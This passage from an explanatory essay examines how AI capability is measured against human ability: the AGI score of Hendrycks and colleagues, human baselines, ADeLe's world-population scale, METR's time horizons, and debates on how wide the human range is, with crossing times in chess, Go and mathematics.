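In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many colleagues use an imagined well-educated adult as their standard instead of percentiles. An AGI must match or exceed this adult's versatility and proficiency. They divide ability into ten areas, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each area is worth 10 points. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57.

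GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and none for storing new long-term memories. The total depends on giving every area the same weight. If only the first three counted, GPT-5 would be 97% of the way to AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to combining abilities into one number fully applies here.

The score is also capped at the level of a well-educated adult. A machine that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that knows only what such an adult knows. Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore use the score to show where a machine falls short of that level, which was their main purpose, but not to measure how far it exceeds it.

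### Problems with human baselines

Calculating a percentile requires scores from real people. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in a 2025 position paper, *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*, and found many of them poor. Romero and colleagues, whose group includes Wei, found that testers repeatedly used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and did not report how uncertain the human scores were.

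Small samples are least reliable at the top of the range. To rate a machine a Virtuoso, testers have to know how well the best 1% of skilled adults perform. A random sample of 30 skilled adults has a 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% chance of including nobody from that 1%. Testers would need 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A machine that beats all 30 people in a typical baseline may well perform worse than many thousands of people who were not tested.

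Uncertainty is a problem in the middle of the range too. Suppose ten people take a test, with an average score of 70% and a standard deviation of 15 points. The average for the group they come from could plausibly be between about 59% and 81%. If a model scores 75%, this baseline is too imprecise to show whether the model is above or below the human average. A headline that reports only "75% against 70%" omits this uncertainty.

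Random sampling would fix some of these faults, but most testers would still sample from a narrow group, such as students or people who do paid tasks online. Romero and colleagues try to avoid this problem by comparing machines with everyone alive.

### A scale fixed by the world population

Romero and colleagues start from ADeLe, a scheme that Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025 for rating what a question demands of whoever answers it. ADeLe has 18 scales, which its designers call dimensions. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a question is and its "volume", which is roughly the time it takes to read and complete. A language model uses written criteria to rate each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. A long but simple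 proofreading task, for instance, would rate high on volume and low on reasoning.

These criteria describe the question and involve no human scores. Romero and colleagues turn the levels into a world-population scale by tying each one to a share of humanity:

L = −log_B(p),

where L is the level, p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the base. The base is the factor by which the number of successful people shrinks from one level to the next. With a base of 10, everyone passes a level-0 task, one person in ten passes a level-1 task, and one in a hundred passes a level-2 task. On this scale a machine can be far ahead of the typical person in one ability and behind in another, and both gaps have the same unit.

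The scale meets Stevens's condition for a ratio scale under this formula. Level 0 is a true zero, where nobody fails, and changing the base only multiplies every level by a constant. "Twice the level" has a concrete meaning because passing a level-4 task is as rare as passing both of two unrelated level-2 tasks. The level-4 task need not be twice as hard in any other sense.

Romero and colleagues also give a second formula, a rule of thumb from the original ADeLe work:

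L = log_B(√B / p) = ½ − log_B(p).

This version raises every level by a half. With a base of 10, about 32% of people then pass a level-1 task, and about 260,000 living people pass a level-5 task, compared with 82,000 under the unshifted formula. The shift places level 1 in the middle of the band from 10% to 100%, which is convenient for sorting questions. However, it also moves the zero, which implies that 316% of people pass a level-0 task. The unshifted formula is better for measurement, and the figures below use it unless otherwise noted.

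#### From five tests to all of humanity

Zhou and colleagues had simply assumed a base of 10 for every scale. To check this, Romero and colleagues needed to know what share of humanity can answer particular questions. No one has tested a random sample of humanity, so they collected human results on about 800 text-only questions from five sources:

- PISA, an international school assessment: 64 questions that 15-year-olds in 57 countries answered in 2009.
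- TIMSS, an assessment of mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8: 300 questions, with results from 30 countries.
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests: 25 questions. The original sample was nearly 97,000 people, about three quarters of them in the United States.
- UK Biobank, a health study of people aged 40 to 69: 13 questions with a two-minute time limit, which 168,415 people took.
- ReliabilityBench, a test designed for language models: 401 questions that 189 residents of the United States and Britain answered.

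Romero and colleagues then used language models to estimate how the rest of the world would do. One PISA question, which 19% of the pupils answered correctly, gives a formula linking the length of a man's pace to the number of steps he takes each minute, and asks for his walking speed. The researchers gave a model the question, a description of the pupils and the 19% figure, and asked what percentage of everyone alive would answer correctly, taking into account schooling, forgetting, age and illness. They used five models and 27 wordings of each prompt.

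They couldn't check these estimates directly because the true figures are unknown, so they tested the method on an easier problem. They gave a model the results of one subgroup, such as younger test-takers or the pupils of one country, and had it estimate the success rate of the full sample. On average, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

Those errors can be compared with the error from assuming, without a language model, that the full sample does exactly as well as the subgroup. On ICAR that assumption is off by 0.068, roughly twice the models' error. On TIMSS it is off by 0.129, about the same as the models, and it orders the questions by difficulty better than they do. The models had the most trouble with countries whose school systems differ from those of the English-speaking world. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the real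 results in a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only 0.02 in a cluster that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt.

Going from a sample to the whole world is a much bigger step than going from a subgroup to its own sample, and here the models disagreed. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. Some difference is to be expected, because most adults have forgotten the school mathematics that pupils still know. But these estimates can't all be close to the truth, and Romero and colleagues have no data to show which are.

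#### What level 5 means on different scales

Romero and colleagues used world estimates for each question to fit a separate base for each scale. For each scale, they kept the questions whose highest demand was on that scale and measured how fast the success rate fell as the assigned level rose. The bases differed widely. The table applies some of them to 8.2 billion people. At base 10, the calculation for level 5 is 8.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁵ = 82,000 people.

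| Scale | Base | Living people who pass level 5 | Level at which one person is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's original assumption | 10 | 82,000 | 9.9 |
| Volume | 32 | 245 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,800 | 8.1 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.4 million | 14.0 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 780 million | 48.6 |

A few hundred people would match a machine at level 5 for volume, while nearly a tenth of humanity would match one at level 5 for comprehension. Anyone who compared the two scores without correcting the bases would think a machine with both scores was equally remarkable at each. After correcting the bases, Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

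The exact head counts are not very reliable. Romero and colleagues fitted each base to the average difficulty at no more than five levels, and the line for comprehension fits poorly. The line for social reasoning slopes the wrong way, so harder questions appear easier, probably because the data contain very few hard ones. The fitted lines also miss the zero point. Reading the volume line directly, instead of using only its slope, changes the number of people who pass level 5 from 245 to between 900 and 2,900, depending on which of the two formulas is used.

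Counting everyone alive also makes "human level" easier for a machine to reach. Romero and colleagues point out that the world population includes babies and people with dementia, so its average is lower than that of healthy, educated adults. They reply that the population only fixes the scale, much as the freezing and boiling of water fix the Celsius scale, and that one can then place any group of people on it. This is a good answer as long as people report the level itself rather than shortening it to "human level".

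At base 10, a task near level 9.9 is one that only one living person could do, so human performance cannot calibrate the scale beyond that point. Level 12 would describe a task that one person in a trillion could do, but there aren't a trillion people. In practice, the human data stop at much lower levels. If only one of ReliabilityBench's 189 participants answers a question correctly, the success rate is about 0.5%, which is level 2.3. UK Biobank had enough participants to detect rarer successes, but its 13 questions were designed for ordinary adults to attempt in two minutes. Levels 3 to 5 are therefore based mostly on language models' estimates of how people would perform, and the scale cannot place a machine that does better than everyone.

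### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

ADeLe's volume scale is based on the time a competent person needs for a task. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, turned human working time into the best-known measure of AI progress. Its unit is a length of time rather than a share of the population, so beating the best person does not exhaust the scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

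1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task.
2. The AI model attempts every task six times with the same instructions. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.

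The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. It would have a 35% chance of success on an eight-hour task, and would reach 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

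When models succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for four hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it does not have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

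The "human" in this measure is a skilled professional, averaging about five years of experience, who has never seen the project before. METR compares this person to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so the same model would have a shorter horizon if METR timed those engineers instead. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

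Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, using 170 tasks. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains how METR's measure solved a problem with ordinary tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-2 scored 32%, GPT-3 44% and GPT-4 86%. Leading models have since scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't get much higher by answering correctly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Such scores don't show how much better one model is than another. By METR's measure, GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours, or 5,400 times as long.

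#### Is a tenfold longer task always the same step?

Time is a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one task takes 5,400 times as long as another, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to avoid saying that it is 5,400 times as hard. METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a machine by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to fit a curve in which that amount could vary.

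They found that tasks get harder for machines at a fairly steady rate as they get longer, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Their curve predicted successes on held-out data better than METR's did. On this curve, a model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The small rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes weakens any comparison that involves GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes, but it matters much less for recent models, whose horizons are far beyond that range.

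The human times also have gaps. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task, and that for 29% of the tasks it had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also finds that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if all the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

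Each of these changes shifts the doubling time by less than 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which leaves the growth between models unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the doubling time, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. For now, the growth rate is better established than the horizon of any particular model.

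#### The 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and corrected or removed some flawed ones. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

The long-run trend stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
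|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023 because METR did not retest those models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revision measures a slightly different quantity.

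*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, combined the trends for the newest models into a doubling of time horizons every three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. A commenter said that horizons at an 80% success rate had recently grown more slowly than those at 50%. The two had always moved together before, so some readers suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% figures.

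### An exponential or a sigmoid?

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. Many technologies grow this way at first and then level off, following a sigmoid over time, the same S shape as METR's success curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. In their analysis, the sigmoid fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

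This comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. A five-minute error hardly matters for GPT-5, which has a horizon of over two hours, but it is larger than GPT-4's entire horizon by METR's revised figures. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR's method counts a 10% error equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves minimise different errors and are not directly comparable.

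They also proposed an explanation for a slowdown. In their model, a system's horizon depends on two technologies whose effects multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" means what a model can do without working through a problem step by step, and "reasoning" means what it gains from training to work that way, a method OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid, and because reasoning rises as base ability levels off, their product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. After that, only a new breakthrough could keep the growth exponential.

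The simple sigmoid predicts that horizons will level off between three and four hours. A sigmoid reaches half of its maximum at its inflection point, and the best models released around June 2025, the inflection point here, had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's old tasks. But in February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a lower confidence bound of 5 hours. The two-part model allows for later growth, but it implies a slowdown after mid-2026, and METR's figures from November show no slowdown.

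Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast. Their argument still holds even though their curve failed. The early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a sigmoid, since tiny differences in early data can produce very different maximums. But for the same reason, the data cannot rule out a maximum. If each wave of growth needs a new technique, the trend will continue only as long as researchers keep finding new ones.

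### Tasks too long to time

METR's scale has no maximum in principle, but any set of tasks has a longest one. According to Lee, the hardest tasks of early 2026 take a human about 30 hours. One example is fixing the controls of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curves despite slipping. When a model begins to solve tasks like these, METR has few failures left for estimating the limit of the model's ability.

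The uncertainty then becomes much larger. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the expanded task set "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR after making the brain-based forecasts described earlier, guessed in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6's result of 12 hours made that guess look much too low, as Cotra admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human times for them are often guesses, but still concluded that progress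 had been faster than expected.

Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts cost at least $32,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many of them would have to leave their jobs for a month. At this length, people to compare against become scarce for practical reasons, long before the tasks exceed human ability.

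#### The November 2026 update

METR's next update came out on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had put a horizon of that length, about 40 hours, at the upper end of the likely range for the end of the year.

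METR also added tasks that a program cannot grade. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

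Models were therefore improving at this kind of work too, but METR can't easily put the improvement on the same scale as the rest, because calculating a horizon requires each attempt to be a clear success or failure. If the result is a matter of opinion, researchers first have to agree on what counts as success, and a slightly stricter judge could reduce a week-long horizon to an hour-long one. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

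Results from inside AI companies are also far below the headline figures. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, easily checked tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that, for the same models at an 80% success rate, METR's scale gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal tasks do and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale and 12 minutes on OpenAI's tasks, a 133-fold difference.

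Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from an index of scores on other benchmarks, not from METR's own tests, so the ratio of 133 also includes the errors of that conversion. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, METR's description of its own tasks gives reason to expect a large gap, because they come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or the history of a company's code. An employee who already knows all of that can do in 12 minutes what might take a newcomer a day. The two measurements compare machines with different people, and the shorter one is more relevant to an employer who wants to replace an experienced worker.

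The human side of the comparison also becomes uncertain when the work is long and loosely defined because, as Lee observes, we struggle to judge human workers too. Goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was any good. METR could pay an engineer for two months of such work and still not know whether to record it as a success.

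## How wide the range of human ability is

Percentiles do not show how much a machine had to improve to move from the 10th percentile of human performers to the 99th. That depends on the human range, which is the distance on a given measure between weak and outstanding performers. If the range is narrow, a machine that has just caught up with weak performers may soon outdo everyone. If it is wide, machines will be better than some people and worse than others for years or decades, and employers and governments will have that long to adjust.

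### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that the human range is narrow in the essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In everyday life we deal only with other people, so intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky draws a longer scale that starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, and then the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. The scale continues beyond any human.

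Yudkowsky puts the two people so close together because their brains share a design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was Einstein. He also sees no reason to put Einstein near the right-hand end of the scale, since Einstein had to do physics with a brain that evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat.

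Bostrom brought the argument to a much larger audience in a 2015 TED talk. In the transcript, Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he compares Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Only 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor. Complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so whatever makes Witten's brain different can't be very complicated.

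Bostrom then turned Yudkowsky's line into a forecast. In his forecast, AI starts at zero and needs many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. It then continues past human level without stopping, and surpasses Witten moments later.

The example of Kanzi and Witten partly undermines this forecast. Bostrom uses it to show that minor changes to a brain can have enormous effects. If so, the minor differences between two people's brains might also have large effects, and their shared design is weak evidence that they perform alike. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, includes the opposite objection, that much larger increases in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. Either way, the size of a change to a brain is a poor guide to the size of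 its effect.

### Which distance does the line show?

At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein should be "way off on the right" in Yudkowsky's diagram. Yudkowsky was speechless, and attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap between people who had grown up with science fiction about planet-sized minds and people who had not.

Readers on Overcoming Bias, a blog that carried the essay, had a simpler explanation. One of them, Anna Salamon, pointed out that the line could show how much effort it takes to design a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. In design effort, the gap between chimpanzees and people is obviously far larger than any gap between people, because evolution took far longer to produce it. This is less obvious for accomplishment, since neither the chimpanzee nor the village idiot has contributed to theoretical physics.

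Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales but doubted that they would diverge very much. A scale such as "number of times this person has invented general relativity" can make Einstein's lead arbitrarily large, but he thought only humans would find such a scale natural. Achievements also depend on circumstances. If one of two identical Einsteins went to a lunatic asylum while the other did physics, their recorded accomplishments would be very different.

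This is a good reason not to count achievements, but it leaves open what to count instead. Another reader objected that everyone can agree on the order of mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein without knowing the scale. In Stevens's terms, Yudkowsky and Hofstadter had an ordinal scale and were arguing about its intervals. A third reader noticed that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts would put the mouse right next to Einstein. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that intelligence does not reduce to one quantity, there is no single line on which to place all four.

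Some readers thought people differ more in some kinds of thinking than in others. Nearly everyone learns a language and works out what other people want without being taught, and chimpanzees fall well short of that. People differ more in deliberate reasoning. One reader's impression was that people who are good at it do more of it in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime. No data supported that figure, but one can accept the distinction without it.

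Measured performance often varies a lot. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. Both gaps are among people who had already chosen science or mathematics. A forum post, *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, suggests that in many skills the typical practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world.

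A researcher's output depends on colleagues and funding as well as ability, and AI Impacts itself warns that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain part of these gaps. A student who scores zero on the Putnam found the questions too hard but may still know a great deal of mathematics, so a score of 100 doesn't mean infinitely more ability.

### Harmful mutations and broken rocket cars

Even if the brains of the village idiot and Einstein are nearly identical, a machine might take a long time to get from one level to the other. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains why with an analogy. Imagine a set of rocket cars that share one design, where some can go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move because they have broken parts. An inventor whose homemade car reaches two miles an hour has matched the slowest rocket car, but is still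 far from having a fast one. Repairing the rocket car takes an afternoon because somebody has already done the design work, whereas improving the homemade car to the same speed might take two centuries.

Human brains may differ in a similar way. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. This leaves a spread of ability in the population, however hard it would be to design a better brain. If much of human variation comes from such damage, Einstein's brain is a better-working copy of the same design as the village idiot's, and the small difference between them does not show that engineers can easily cross the gap. Grace's argument removes a reason to expect a quick crossing, but it isn't evidence for a slow one.

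Mutations can't fully explain human differences either. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that a general fault, such as less efficient neurons, should make a person worse at nearly everything. Scores on different mental tests correlate, but many people are brilliant in several fields and hopeless at mathematics. The essay considers other possible causes without settling on one.

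### The falling Einstein and the rising mouse

The blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data on games, in which computers took decades to go from mediocre to outstanding play. He tries to reconcile the two in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He first considers harmful mutations, but finds that they don't solve the main puzzle. They explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

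Alexander next suggests that human brains are powerful but badly suited to tasks such as chess. The brain does difficult calculations whenever we catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. A strong chess player may be someone who can use more of the brain's underlying power. But driving should suit our brains very well, and Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers. The stall has since ended, but the cars did spend years within the human range.

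Alexander next suggests that machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall in the human range. He finds it surprising that this happens so often. One of his commenters gave a good explanation, that we hold contests between people and computers only at tasks where both have a chance, and not at tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

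Alexander thought the best explanation was that Hofstadter was right and the human range is enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project starts at zero and gains four points a year, it matches the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12½ and Einstein after 50, so it spends three quarters of those 50 years inside the human range. Alexander invented these scores, and they show only that an enormous human range is consistent with both chimpanzees being much less intelligent than people and AI taking a long time to cross the human range.

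He looked for numbers in the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of 5, against 3 for chimpanzee to human), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5, against 2 for mouse to chimpanzee). Nobody knows which calculation corresponds to intelligence, if either does.

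Brain volume has the same problem and others. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. Alexander concluded that the largest and smallest human brains differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, but by his figures the first difference is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is at least 550. He also notes that volume doesn't reflect mutations that make a brain less efficient without shrinking it.

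Alexander uses whales to argue that one species could contain this much variation. Most of the variation in size among animals is among whales, he says, and two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. Once there was a niche where very large bodies were useful, they evolved within a couple of million years. He adds that if something similar happened with human intelligence, then intelligence must be easy to scale up, so a wide human range is not entirely reassuring about the pace of AI.

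### Ability to learn and ability to perform

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated chess player on record, has practised for hours a day since he was five. Training accounts for most of the gap between him and someone who has never played. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* argues that the dispute over the range of human ability confuses how well people learn with how well they perform what they have learned. Most people could learn chess, whereas no mouse could, so people may be close together in learning ability even though their chess ratings are far apart.

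The essay applies the same distinction to machines. When AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it had passed the best people at playing Go. But it had needed about 100 million games to match Lee, 2,000 times as many as he had played (perhaps 50,000).

Training clearly explains part of the human range. The evidence that people learn at similar rates is much weaker, and is mostly observations such as people reading and following lectures at about the same speed. Some people fail to learn calculus however hard they try. The essay attributes this to "broken parts", as Grace does, and expects people without any to learn almost equally well. It also says there are hardly any such people, which makes the claim hard to test.

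### How long machines took to cross

If a task has a usable record of machine performance, one can look up how long machines took to cross the human range instead of arguing about brains. AI Impacts picks a lower mark, usually a human beginner, and an upper mark, usually the best human performer, then finds the first year in which any program reached each mark.

Chess has the best data, because players have Elo ratings based on their wins and losses. A beginner has about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. Carlsen's record is 2,882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first program at beginner level in 1957, relying on an unsourced graph by Moravec. It puts the first program above the top of the human range in 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902, so the crossing took about 49 years. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory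 over Kasparov, because winning one match does not establish a higher rating than his.

That is an average gain of 43 points a year, and programs kept gaining at a similar rate after they had surpassed every human player. At that rate, programs would take 33 years to go from the level of an average player to Rybka's, and 16 years from the level of a professional. Measuring the human range in chess from professionals instead of beginners can shrink it by two thirds.

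In Go, the first program appeared in 1968, and programs were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the end of the crossing from beginner to top human play to 2017. In May of that year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would win more than half.

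| Task | Lower mark | Upper mark | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than the best person | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than the best person | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Better than the best person | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

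The draughts and image figures come from summaries by AI Impacts. Korzekwa (2020) dates the StarCraft crossing from 1998 to 2018. Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) adds backgammon, where the crossing took about two decades.

On Yudkowsky's line, a machine improving steadily would spend far longer below the village idiot than between the village idiot and Einstein. The opposite happened in chess and Go. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, and programs then took 49 years to cross the human range. In Go, programs took at most 19 years to reach beginner level and over 30 more to pass the champion.

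However, games are a poor test of the left-hand part of the line. Mice don't play chess, and a human beginner plays it about as badly as anyone who knows the rules can. A programmer gives the machine those rules, which skips everything that separates a beginner from a mouse. The record therefore shows that the range of human chess players is wide compared with the space below them on the Elo scale, but it can't show that the range of human minds is wide compared with their distance from a mouse.

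Go programs played at amateur level for decades, then passed all the professionals in less than two years. As late as September 2015, according to Alexander, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol six months later and Ke Jie fourteen months after that. If the human range means the differences between people who have trained seriously, the record in Go looks much more like Bostrom's train.

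Machines didn't always take decades to cross the range of human ability. ENIAC was faster than every human calculator as soon as it worked, and Grace acknowledges that machines also crossed the range quickly in some easy or narrow tasks. Board games make up much of AI Impacts' list partly because they have ratings and long histories.

General AI might also cross the human range faster than chess programs did because it might gain more from each doubling of hardware. Grace reports that a chess program gains only 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling. For human brains, Grace made a rough estimate from the correlation between brain size and intelligence, which is about one third. A brain twice the average size would be 7 standard deviations above average, which suggests about 2 standard deviations more intelligence and perhaps 300 more Elo points. Covering the roughly 2,080 points between a beginner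 and Carlsen would take 35 to 69 doublings at 30 to 60 points each, but only about 7 at 300 points each. Grace calls every step of this calculation problematic, and a correlation among people with ordinary head sizes is weak evidence about a brain twice as large.

### Mathematics and the Olympiad

Language models crossed much of the human range in mathematics in a few years. In October 2021, OpenAI tested a system on arithmetic word problems. The system got 55% right, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve got 60%.

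The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on it, a gold-medal result, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). A year later, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (the owner of RedNote), scored 100%, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes a statement from the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Huawei's 42 points. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

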